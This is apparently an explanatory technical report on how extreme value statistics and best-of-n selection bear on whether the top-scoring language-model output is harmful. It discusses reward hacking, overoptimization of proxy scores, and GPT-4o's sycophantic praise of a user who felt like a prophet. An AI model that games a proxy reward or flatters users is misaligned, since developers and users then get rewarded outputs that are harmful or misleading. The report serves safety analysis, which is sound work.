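# Predicting when the top-scoring AI output is a harmful one: what extreme value statistics can and cannot tell

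## Why might the highest-scoring output be a harmful one?

A language model is a program that takes a text prompt and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It gives each candidate for the next token a probability that depends on all the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Software draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so asking the same question twice usually produces two different answers.

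Developers use that variety by having the model produce many outputs for one prompt, scoring each with an automatic measure of quality, and keeping the one with the highest score. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. The score only approximates what the developers care about, and keeping the top scorer selects from the extreme upper end of the scores, where there is usually the least data to support the approximation. The selected output may therefore be one the developers meant to forbid. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and extrapolates beyond them, seems well suited to estimating how likely that is, and this report examines how well it does so.

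### Reward models and their errors

The score often comes from a reward model. This is typically a language model with an altered final layer, so that it outputs a single number instead of text. Developers train it on comparisons: a person looks at two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers. The standard version assumes that a judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability

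$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}},$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, a lead of three points to 95%. Only the difference matters. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, so a score of 7 means little until one knows what other outputs get.

The number is called the proxy score, and what it should measure is called the true value. The two differ for several reasons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the score compresses truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into one number, so very different behaviours, such as giving a valid proof and fabricating one, can get the same score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) points out that human judgements are also biased and always too few. The score is therefore a guess when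 an answer is unlike anything in the training comparisons.

Other kinds of grader have the same problem, but it arises differently. Some developers use a second language model as the judge, and its blind spots affect the score. Others use an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program. This is more objective but narrow, since a program can pass every test and still do something nobody wanted.

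An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which made the model extremely sycophantic, shows what such an error can look like. When one user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", the model praised and encouraged the idea. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce this behaviour when it gives too much weight to supportive answers and too little to accurate ones. People like supportive answers, and that is usually harmless.

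### Three ways of pushing on a score

Best-of-$n$ is the simplest way to optimize outputs for a proxy score. It draws $n$ outputs independently from the base model, meaning the model before any selection or further training against the score, and returns the one with the highest score. It does not change the model.

Search applies the same idea to unfinished outputs. Software splits a long piece of work, such as a chain of reasoning, into steps. At each step, it generates several candidates, scores them and continues from the most promising. The scores can come from a process reward model, which grades each step and not just the finished answer. One output may then result from dozens of small selections.

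In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. When the scores come from a reward model that developers trained on human preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After enough training, a single draw may be an output that the base model would have produced once in a million tries.

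To compare these methods one needs some measure of how far the outputs have moved from the base model. The usual choice is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability of output $x$ under the base model and $P(x)$ its probability after selection or training. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If a method returned only outputs from the top-scoring 1% of what the base model produces, and left their relative frequencies alone, the divergence would be $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reward, in the hope that the reward model is still accurate close to home.

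Any of these methods can lead to overoptimization, where the proxy score keeps rising while the true value falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### Why the winner is usually overrated

Suppose ten bakeries make equally good bread, and a visitor marks one loaf from each. The marks are fair on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, perhaps because the loaf came out of the oven late or the visitor was hungry. The visitor then declares the bakery with the highest mark the best in town. On average, that mark will be 1.54 points too high, because choosing the highest mark selects the bakery with the largest error in its favor.

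Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect and showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. In their figures, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, the chosen option is overrated by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two equal options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The overrating grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, link best-of-n to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item most.

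Choosing by score can still work well. If three bakeries are one point apart in true quality, the visitor finds the best one 73% of the time and overrates the winner by only 0.22 points. The choice is harmed only by errors that differ between candidates. A reward model that overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

An output can be overrated without being harmful. Suppose one bakery adds a banned sweetener that tastes wonderful and makes people ill. The visitor's marks measure only taste, so this loaf has a better than even chance of beating any single honest rival. More tasting won't help, because the loaf's advantage doesn't come from random error that would average out. A harmful output can reach the top through a lucky error in its score, or because it has a property, such as an encouraging tone, that the grader rewards for reasons unconnected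 with the harm. If the grader detects the harm and marks it down heavily enough, choosing the top-scoring output makes things safer.

### Harm, rank and tails

A harmful output here is one of a kind the developer disallows, such as working instructions for a poison gas or code that deletes a user's files. The base harm rate, $p$, is the probability that a single unselected output is harmful, and it depends heavily on the prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "elicitation probability" for the probability that one fixed prompt produces one specified behaviour.

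Raw scores have no natural zero, so it helps to replace them with ranks. The score rank $u$ of an output is the share of the base model's outputs that score lower, so an output with $u=0.99$ scores higher than 99% of them. This conversion, which Khalaf and colleagues also use, turns any continuous distribution of scores into an even spread between 0 and 1. The harm rate $h(u)$ is the probability that an output at rank $u$ is harmful. The average of $h(u)$ over all ranks is $p$.

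That average can hide a much higher harm rate among the top-scoring outputs. Suppose a model has a base harm rate of 1%, but 30% of the outputs in the top thousandth of scores are harmful. Those harmful outputs contribute only 0.03 percentage points to the 1%, so they would barely affect the result of a test on randomly drawn outputs. However, the highest-scoring of 1,000 draws comes from the top three thousandths about 95% of the time.

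How large the highest values get depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how fast the probability of exceeding $x$ falls as $x$ grows. A tail is light if this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential, so that $e^{tx}\,P(X>x)$ goes to infinity for every $t>0$. The table includes two light-tailed distributions, a normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and an exponential with mean 1, and one heavy-tailed distribution, a Pareto with $P(X>x)=1/x^2$ for $x\ge 1$.

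| Chance of exceeding | Normal (light) | Exponential (light) | Pareto (heavy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 148 | 1 in 25 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³, roughly | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 20 | 1 in 10⁸⁸, roughly | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 400 |

The three distributions' probabilities of exceeding 2 are within about a factor of ten of each other, and someone with fifty samples could easily mistake one distribution for another. The differences are much larger further out. A quarter of Pareto values above 10 are also above 20, compared with 1 in 22,000 for the exponential.

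Heavy tails also change how a large total is likely to be made up. Height has a light tail, so if two strangers have a combined height of four metres, both are probably tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two strangers have a combined fortune of two billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it. A common toy model, which Gao and colleagues also use, treats the proxy score as the true value plus an independent error. In this model, a very high score can come from a good output with some luck or from an ordinary output with an enormous error. Which is more likely depends on how heavy the tails of the value and the error are.

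### Any harmful output, or the one that wins?

Whether at least one of the $n$ outputs is harmful and whether the selected output is harmful are similar questions with very different answers.

If each draw independently has probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful output in $n$ draws is $1-(1-p)^n$. This chance never falls as $n$ grows. With $p$ at 1%, it is about 10% for ten draws, 63% for a hundred, and nearly 100% for a thousand. This any-harm probability is the right measure when every output reaches someone. Jones and colleagues study that situation, in which a developer tests a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then releases it to answer billions. For the gravest risks, even one failure is too many. Each query has its own elicitation probability $p_i$, so the formula becomes $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$.

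Best-of-n, though, keeps only the highest-scoring output. The chance that this output is harmful depends on how harm is related to score, and it can rise or fall with $n$. If score is independent of harm, the chance is $p$ for any $n$. If harmful outputs always outscore harmless ones, it equals the probability that at least one of the $n$ outputs is harmful. If they always score lower, the selected output is harmful only when all $n$ are, which has probability $p^n$. With a hundred draws and a 1% base harm rate, the chance can therefore be anywhere from practically zero to 63%, even if $p$ is known exactly.

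(The discarded outputs don't always drop out of the picture. If the grader has to run a candidate program in order to score it, a destructive program does its damage before anyone selects anything, and any-harm is the relevant number again.)

Research on getting correct answers from language models uses the same two quantities, but for correct outputs instead of harmful ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses "coverage" for the chance that at least one of $N$ samples is correct, and treats the chance that the selected sample is correct separately. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures the shortfall between the two and aims to close it. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) writes that "selection measures what ships." For harmful outputs, the shortfall is desirable because it means that the samples included harmful outputs that the grader did not select.

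### Harmful is not the same as wrong

Most of the experimental evidence concerns outputs that are wrong or merely worse, rather than harmful. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) sorts responses into correct and incorrect. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a study of reward hacking under best-of-n, points to a public collection of correctness labels for mathematics, science and coding questions. Gao and colleagues use a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, so a drop in their true value means that the gold model gives a response a lower score, and the response may not be dangerous. Researchers have a practical reason for these choices, since deciding what counts as harmful is slower and more contentious than checking responses against an answer key.

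The probability calculations for wrong outputs also work for harmful ones, because they need only a yes-or-no label on each output. The measured numbers may not carry over. Wrong answers are common, so a few hundred labelled outputs will usually contain plenty of them, while a kind of harm with a base rate of 1 in 100,000 appears on average once in 100,000 outputs. An output can also be wrong but harmless, like a botched sum, or accurate but harmful, like a recipe for chlorine gas, which a grader that rewards accuracy will push up the ranking. Evidence that a reward model keeps wrong answers out of the top ranks is therefore weak evidence about how it ranks harmful ones.

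Suppose a developer has proxy scores for some thousands of outputs from the base model and harm labels for some of them, and plans to select much harder than in any test so far. Extreme value theory describes how large the top score will be, but the developer wants to know $h(u)$ as $u$ approaches 1, and scores without harm labels contain no information about that.

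## What exactly is the chance that the best of n is harmful?

A developer who knew $h(u)$ at every rank could calculate exactly the chance $H_n$ that best-of-$n$ returns a harmful output. The calculation needs no model of the tail and assumes only that the $n$ draws are independent and that no two get the same score. The base harm rate $p$ is $H_1$.

### From one draw to the winner

An unselected output's score rank falls below a given level $u$ with probability $u$. The winner's rank falls below $u$ only if all $n$ ranks do, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, $nu^{n-1}$, which is the Beta$(n,1)$ density. It is flat for one draw and concentrates near 1 as $n$ grows. With 64 draws, half of all winners outrank at least 98.9% of the base model's outputs.

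To bring in harm, look at the first of the $n$ draws and suppose its rank is $u$. It is harmful with probability $h(u)$. It wins if the other $n-1$ draws all rank lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$ whether or not it is harmful. The chance that the first draw is harmful and also wins is therefore the average of $h(u)\,u^{n-1}$ over all ranks. The same goes for each of the other draws, and only one of them can win, so the total is $n$ times as large:

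$$H_n=\int_0^1 h(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

Khalaf and colleagues used this framework of ranks and Beta distributions to study reward hacking under best-of-$n$. *Whether or Where?* credits them for the framework and proves the identity much as above, for any bounded true value and not just a yes-or-no label. The identity also holds across many prompts if each output is ranked against others for the same prompt and $h(u)$ is the average harm rate at rank $u$ over the prompts.

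### Only the order of the scores matters

The scores do not appear in the integral. Doubling every score, or taking its logarithm, does not change the result, because the same output still has the highest score. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out this invariance and conjecture that it makes best-of-$n$ harder to hack than standard RLHF.

It also limits what extreme value theory can show from the scores alone. If scores follow the exponential distribution with mean 1, halving them and then replacing each halved score $s$ with $e^s$ gives scores that follow the Pareto distribution with $P(X>x)=1/x^2$. This turns a light tail into a heavy one, but best-of-$n$ still returns the same outputs. So a heavy tail in the proxy scores is not, on its own, evidence for or against harm. The chance that the best of $n$ is harmful depends on how the scores of harmful outputs compare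 with those of harmless ones at the high end of the range.

The winner tends to rank higher among the base model's outputs as $n$ grows, and about 63% of the time it comes from the top $1/n$. *Whether or Where?* shows that if two harm curves differ only in the top fraction $\delta$ of ranks, their values of $H_n$ differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$, which is never more than $n\delta$. Harmful outputs in the top 1 in 10,000 can therefore add at most one percentage point to the chance that the best of 100 is harmful, but up to about 63 points when $n=10{,}000$.

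As $n$ keeps growing, $H_n$ approaches whatever value $h(u)$ approaches as $u$ goes to 1. (The limit laws of extreme value theory describe how large the winning score gets, and this result doesn't need them.)

Real graders do produce ties, which weaken the selection. For example, an automatic checker might pass 30% of candidate programs, with software choosing at random among those that pass. With ten candidates, the chance that none passes is below 3%, so the result is nearly always a random passing program. Going to a thousand candidates makes almost no difference, and the harm rate stays close to the rate among passing programs.

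### A ceiling that needs no tail

Since the winner is one of the $n$ draws, the any-harm probability is a ceiling on $H_n$:

$$H_n\le 1-(1-p)^n\le np.$$

The second inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. This is true even if the draws are not independent. For example, if the software forces candidates to differ from one another, $np$ is still an upper bound as long as each draw, taken by itself, is harmful with probability $p$.

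$H_n$ reaches the any-harm probability when every harmful output outscores every harmless one, so that $h(u)$ is 1 above rank $1-p$ and 0 below it.

The ceiling gives a target for the base model. A developer who runs best-of-100 and wants fewer than 1 in 10,000 returned outputs to be harmful will meet that goal if $p$ is below one in a million, however bad the grader is.

 The requirement is strict, but a developer can check it without knowing anything about tails.

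The base harm rate usually differs between prompts. Putting the average $p$ into $1-(1-p)^n$ still gives a valid ceiling, because the formula rises more and more slowly as $p$ grows, but the ceiling may be far too high. Suppose a 0.1% harm rate comes entirely from one prompt in a thousand, to which the model always responds harmfully. Selection then cannot change whether the output is harmful, so the harm rate is 0.1% at every $n$.

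The next table keeps $p$ at 0.1% and changes only where the harmful outputs sit in the ranking.

| Position of the harmful 0.1% | $n=1$ | $n=10$ | $n=64$ | $n=1{,}000$ | $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly through the bottom half | 0.1% | 0.0002% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Unrelated to score | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Spread evenly through the top 1% | 0.1% | 0.96% | 4.7% | 10% | 10% |
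| Always on top | 0.1% | 1.0% | 6.2% | 63% | nearly 100% |

In the third row, a tenth of the outputs in the top 1% are harmful, so $H_n=0.1\times(1-0.99^n)$. This cannot exceed 10%, because a winner from the top 1% is harmless nine times out of ten. In the last row, $H_n$ is at its maximum for every $n$.

The last two rows are almost identical at $n=10$ because best-of-10 rarely gets far enough into the top 1% for the arrangement of outputs inside it to matter. Distinguishing 0.96% from 1.0% by running best-of-10 and labelling the results would take hundreds of thousands of runs. At $n=1{,}000$, the two rates differ by a factor of six.

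### How far selection moves the model

The density $nu^{n-1}$ is at most $n$, while the density of an unselected output's rank is 1 everywhere. Best-of-$n$ can therefore make an output or group of outputs at most $n$ times as probable as it was under the base model, which again gives the ceiling $np$.

The cap survives when the model can produce the same output twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, derive the exact probability that best-of-$n$ returns a particular output $y$. It is $F^n-G^n$, where $F$ is the chance that one draw scores no higher than $y$ and $G$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If all outputs have different scores, $F-G$ is simply the base probability of $y$. Factoring the difference of powers gives the form in which Sessa and colleagues state the result:

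$$F^n-G^n=(F-G)\times F^{\,n-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{G}{F}\right)^{i-1}.$$

The middle factor is at most 1 and is tiny for low-scoring outputs. The sum lies between 1 and $n$. So the whole expression is at most $n$ times the base probability.

Repeated selection multiplies the caps. Sessa and colleagues train a model to imitate best-of-$n$, so that a single draw is about as good as the best of several, and then repeat the process on the new model. They note that applying best-of-$n$ to the outputs of best-of-$n$ is the same as applying best-of-$n^2$ to the original model. A developer who trains a model to imitate best-of-64 and then runs best-of-64 on it with the same score is in effect running best-of-4,096. With $p$ at 0.1%, the ceiling on the harm rate rises from 6.2% to 98%.

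Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, also cap the probability ratio. A $q$-quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as probable. *When to use quantilization* restates Taylor's results that the expected hidden loss is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, and that no other method with the same cap gets a higher expected score. Best-of-64 has the same cap as a quantilizer with $q=1/64$, but its output ranks slightly lower on average (0.985 instead of 0.992) because it sometimes comes from below the top $1/64$.

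Researchers more often report the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$ it follows from the density of the winner's rank:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The $\log n$ comes from the factor $n$. The rest is $n-1$ times the winner's average $\log u$, which is $-1/n$. The divergence is 3.2 nats for best-of-64 and 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000. Since it grows only with the logarithm of $n$, reaching a large divergence takes many samples. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* puts the number needed for 10 nats at around 60,000.

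Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which papers had quoted as exact for years, is in general only an upper bound, because drawing the same output twice counts as a tie. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs. However many draws one takes, selection can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They also prove that if no output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. The error is usually negligible for paragraphs of text, where any exact wording is extremely improbable, but it can be large for one-word answers.

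The KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee against harm than the ratio cap. If we know only that a method's divergence from the base model is 3.2 nats, it could raise a base harm rate of 0.1% to 56%, because the divergence could come entirely from making harmful outputs more probable. Best-of-64 has the same divergence but can raise that rate to at most 6.2%.

### How often the harm rate can change direction

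A developer who sees the harm rate fall from $n=1$ to $n=16$ will want to know whether it keeps falling. Consider what one more draw does. It changes the winner only if it outranks the current one, and the harm rate then moves from its value at the old rank to its value at the new one. The new winner jumps over a given level $u$ if the old winner was below it, which has probability $u^n$, and the extra draw is above it, which has probability $1-u$. Adding up the changes in $h$ over all levels gives

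$$H_{n+1}-H_n=\int_0^1 u^n(1-u)\,dh(u).$$

The weight $u^n(1-u)$ is largest at $u=n/(n+1)$, so an extra draw mostly registers how $h$ changes around the rank of a typical winner.

Suppose that $h(u)$ falls up to some rank $c$ and rises above it. This could happen if a grader recognises ordinary harmful outputs and marks them down, but badly overrates a few unusual ones. The falling part contributes negative terms to the integral and the rising part positive ones. Going from $n$ to $n+1$ multiplies each term by its own $u$, which is below $c$ for the negative terms and above $c$ for the positive ones. The negative terms therefore shrink faster with every extra draw, and once the positive terms outweigh them, they continue to do so. This means $H_n$ can fall and then rise, but it can't fall again after that.

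For instance, suppose 2% of outputs below rank 0.9 are harmful, none between 0.9 and 0.999, and 30% above 0.999. The base harm rate is then 1.8%. Best-of-8 lowers it to 1.1% and best-of-16 to 0.85%, so the grader appears to work. But the rate is back up to 1.9% at $n=64$ and reaches 19% at $n=1{,}000$.

The general result in *Whether or Where?*, the shape-transfer theorem, is that $H_n$ never has more turning points than $h(u)$. Its proof follows the same pattern as Descartes' rule of signs, by which a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have changes of sign:

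1. Treat $n$ as a continuous number, so that the change $H_{n+1}-H_n$ becomes a smooth function of $n$. Each turn of $H_n$ requires this function to cross zero.
2. Let $c$ now be the last rank at which $h$ turns. Divide the function by $c^n$, which leaves its zeros where they were, and differentiate with respect to $n$. This multiplies each term of the integral by $\log(u/c)$, which is negative below $c$ and positive above it.
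3. All the terms below $c$ change sign and those above do not, so the last two stretches of $h$ now have the same sign. One change of sign has disappeared.
4. Between any two zeros of a smooth function its derivative has a zero (Rolle's theorem), so differentiating can lose at most one zero.
5. Repeat until no changes of sign are left. The function then has no zeros, so it can't have started with more zeros than $h$ had turns.

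If harm never becomes more common as rank rises, drawing more samples never makes the top-scoring one more likely to be harmful. If a measured curve of $H_n$ changes direction, $h$ must change direction somewhere too. The reverse doesn't hold, because averaging can smooth out a change of direction in $h$.

Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that the expected true value under best-of-$n$ has at most one turn whatever the relation between rank and true value. A counterexample shows that this is too strong. Suppose the harmful outputs are exactly those with a rank between 0.3 and 0.9 or above 0.9999. The harm rate is then 60% at $n=1$, 72% at $n=2$, about 1% at $n=100$ and 63% at $n=10{,}000$, which makes two turns. The proof fails because it applies a theorem about sign changes, which requires a fixed function, to a function that varies with $n$. The error matters in practice because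 their procedure for choosing $n$ searches for a single best value and could settle on the wrong one. Several turns can also arise in less contrived cases. *Whether or Where?* notes that they can appear when one averages over prompts, for instance if the curve turns early for easy prompts and late for hard ones.

### One labelled pool gives the whole curve

Estimating $H_n$ by brute force means running best-of-$n$ many times and labelling the winners, and then starting again for the next $n$. There is a much cheaper way. Draw $K$ outputs from the base model once, label them, and sort them by proxy score from the lowest, number 1, to the highest, number $K$. Then imagine picking $n$ of the $K$ at random. There are $\binom{K}{n}$ equally likely picks. Output $j$ wins if the pick includes it and the other $n-1$ come from the $j-1$ outputs below it, which can happen in $\binom{j-1}{n-1}$ ways.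 Averaging over all picks gives

$$\hat H_n=\sum_{j=n}^{K}\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{K}{n}}\,y_j,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if output $j$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased for every $n$ up to $K$, and the same labels serve for all of them.

*WebGPT* (2021), a paper on an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web, used this estimator with a second reward model's score in place of $y_j$, because the first reward model might already be overoptimized. The predictions agreed well with human preferences up to $n=64$. When scores tie, *Whether or Where?* replaces each label in the tied group with the group's average, which equals the expected result of breaking ties at random. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) shows that if output $j$ gets the rank $j/(K+1)$, the winner's average rank is exactly $n/(n+1)$ for any $K$, so the size of the pool doesn't bias the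 ranks either.

A small example shows how the weights work. Suppose a pool has five outputs and only the second-best is harmful. For $n=1$, the estimate is 20%, since one output in five is harmful. For $n=2$, there are ten possible pairs, and the harmful output scores highest in the three that pair it with a lower-scoring output, so the estimate is 30%. The estimate is also 30% for $n=3$, then falls to 20% for $n=4$ and zero for $n=5$, where the sample always includes the best output.

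The weight on the top output is $n/K$, and the weights shrink quickly below it. With a pool of 1,000 and $n=64$, the top 45 outputs carry 95% of the weight, so a developer interested only in $n=64$ can leave most of the pool unlabelled. But the estimate is also noisier than the pool size suggests, about as precise as a plain average over 30 labelled outputs. At $n=K$ it depends only on the label of the top output. Averaging over many prompts, each with its own pool, reduces the noise.

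Rare harm is harder to estimate. With a base harm rate of 0.1%, a pool of 1,000 outputs contains one harmful output on average, and 37% of such pools contain none. The estimated harm rate is then zero at every $n$ up to 1,000, even if harmful outputs always score above harmless ones and the true rate at $n=1{,}000$ is 63%. The estimator can't be computed for $n$ larger than the pool, so any figure there depends on an assumption about how $h(u)$ behaves beyond the highest-scoring outputs in the pool.

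## Which tail wins as n grows, the harmful outputs' or the harmless ones'?

Extreme value theory suggests a way to go beyond the labelled pool. We can divide the outputs into harmful and harmless ones and describe how quickly high scores become rare in each group. Best-of-$n$ returns a harmful output exactly when the highest harmful score exceeds the highest harmless one, and the theory describes how each maximum grows with $n$.

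### Three limit laws for the maximum

The largest of $n$ independent draws, $M_n$, keeps moving up as $n$ grows, so its distribution settles down only if one keeps recentring and rescaling it. Let $b_n$ be the centre and $a_n>0$ the spread used for this. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if $(M_n-b_n)/a_n$ has a limiting distribution at all, and the limit is not a single fixed value, then up to a shift and a change of scale it must be

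$$G(x)=\exp\left\{-(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}\right\}\quad\text{where }1+\xi x>0,$$

which becomes $\exp(-e^{-x})$ when the shape parameter $\xi$ is zero. The limit is a Gumbel distribution if $\xi=0$, a Fréchet distribution if $\xi>0$ and a Weibull distribution if $\xi<0$.

The list is this short because the largest of 1,000 draws is also the largest of ten numbers, each of which is the largest of 100 draws. A limiting distribution must therefore keep its shape when we take maxima of draws from it, and only this family does. *How long should a block be?* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) shows that taking the maximum of $m$ values from the family multiplies the spread by $m^{\xi}$. The spread therefore grows with the sample for a Fréchet maximum ($\xi > 0$) and shrinks for a Weibull maximum ($\xi < 0$), which approaches an endpoint.

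The exponential distribution with mean 1 shows how a limit arises. One draw exceeds $\log n+z$ with probability $e^{-z}/n$, so all $n$ draws stay below that level with probability $(1-e^{-z}/n)^n$, which approaches $\exp(-e^{-z})$. Here $b_n=\log n$ and $a_n=1$.

*Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics* (Pruszczyk and Schehr, 2026) measures the growth of the maximum by its "typical value", the level that one of $n$ draws exceeds on average.

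| Limit | Example | Typical maximum of $n$ draws | $n=100$ | $n=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, $\xi=0$ | Exponential, mean 1 | $\log n$ | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| Gumbel, $\xi=0$ | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Fréchet, $\xi=1/2$ | Pareto, $P(X>x)=1/x^2$ | $\sqrt n$ | 10 | 1,000 |
| Weibull, $\xi=-1$ | Uniform between 0 and 1 | $1-1/n$ | 0.99 | 0.999999 |

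The three types correspond only loosely to light and heavy tails. Every tail that falls like a power of $x$ leads to the Fréchet law, but some heavy tails, such as the log-normal's, fall faster than any power and lead to the Gumbel law. Some distributions with a finite upper limit also lead to the Gumbel law. According to *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019), this happens when the density vanishes faster than any power of the distance to the limit. Knowing that two groups of scores are both of Gumbel type is therefore little help in predicting which will have the higher maximum.

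The theorem doesn't cover some graders. If a grader outputs only pass or fail, the maximum is almost always a pass once n is large, and no rescaling gives it a limiting distribution with any spread.

### A contest between two maxima

Among $n$ draws, about $np$ are harmful and about $n(1-p)$ are harmless. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* treats best-of-$n$ as a competition between the highest scores in two such groups, incorrect and correct answers. The same mathematics applies to harmful and harmless outputs.

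Let harmless scores have density $f_0$ and cumulative distribution $F_0$, and harmful scores $f_1$ and $F_1$. The exact chance that the winner is harmful is

$$H_n=np\int f_1(s)\,\big[(1-p)F_0(s)+pF_1(s)\big]^{n-1}ds.$$

This is the earlier integral, taken over scores instead of ranks. The bracketed term is the probability that another draw scores below $s$.

The paper replaces the exact integral with an approximation. It fixes the group sizes at their expected values and gives each maximum its limit law, with a centre and a spread. What happens for large $n$ then depends on the gap between the two centres, measured against the larger of the two spreads:

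- If the gap grows without limit in favour of the harmless maximum, $H_n$ goes to 0.
- If it grows without limit in favour of the harmful maximum, $H_n$ goes to 1.
- If it settles at a finite value, $H_n$ tends to a constant that depends on the gap and the spreads. The paper calls this the critical phase.

There is a shortcut to the same answer. $H_n$ approaches the harm rate at the very top of the ranking, and the odds of harm at score $s$ are

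$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}.$$

If the ratio $f_1/f_0$ goes to infinity at high scores, the top-scoring output is almost certain to be harmful once $n$ is large enough, however rare harmful outputs are. If the ratio goes to zero, the top output is almost certain to be harmless, even if most outputs are harmful. The base harm rate $p$ affects the limit only if the ratio levels off. For example, suppose both groups have exponential tails with mean 1, but every harmful output's score is raised by one point. The ratio is then $e$, or about 2.7, at every high score. With $p$ at 0.1%, $H_n$ levels off at about 0.27% as $n$ grows.

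The approximation with fixed group sizes can underestimate the harm rate when harm is rare. With $p$ at 0.1% and fewer than 1,000 draws, the expected number of harmful outputs is less than one, which the paper rounds down to zero, so the approximate harm rate is also zero. The true rate comes entirely from the occasional batch that contains a harmful output, which is the event a developer worries about.

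### Four patterns

The large-$n$ limit describes only the end of the curve. The start depends on how often a random harmful output scores higher than a random harmless one. Going from one draw to two raises the harm rate if this happens more than half the time, and lowers it if it happens less than half the time. Together, the start and the end give four patterns. In the last column, both groups have normal scores.

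| Harmful output usually wins one-on-one? | Harmful tail wins? | Harm rate as $n$ grows | Normal scores: harmful outputs have |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Falls towards 0 | a lower mean and no larger standard deviation |
| Yes | No | Rises, then falls towards 0 | a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation |
| No | Yes | Falls, then rises towards 1 | a lower mean and a larger standard deviation |
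| Yes | Yes | Rises towards 1 | a higher mean and no smaller standard deviation |

The paper calls the third pattern reward hacking. This pattern is the dangerous one because the grader looks protective in any test with a small $n$. In most of the reward models the paper measured, incorrect answers did have the lower mean and the larger variance.

When scores are normally distributed, the start and end of a curve determine what happens in between, which isn't true for score distributions in general. The logarithm of $f_1/f_0$ is then a quadratic function of the score, so the harm rate changes direction at most once as rank increases. By the shape-transfer theorem, $H_n$ also changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, so only the four patterns in the table are possible.

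The same quadratic explains why the wider of two normal distributions eventually wins even with the lower mean. If harmless scores have mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and harmful scores have $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$, then

$$\log\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}=\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}+\frac{(s-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac{(s-\mu_1)^2}{2\sigma_1^2}.$$

For large $s$, the $s^2$ terms dominate, and their sum is positive whenever $\sigma_1>\sigma_0$. A lower mean for the harmful outputs raises the $n$ at which they become likely to supply the top score, but they still do so eventually. The size of that $n$ matters a great deal because real samples are finite.

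### A crossover formula that leaves out the base rate

The typical maximum of $n$ normal scores is roughly $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. Setting this equal for the two groups and solving for $n$ gives the paper's crossover formula,

$$n^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2}{2(\sigma_1-\sigma_0)^2}\right).$$

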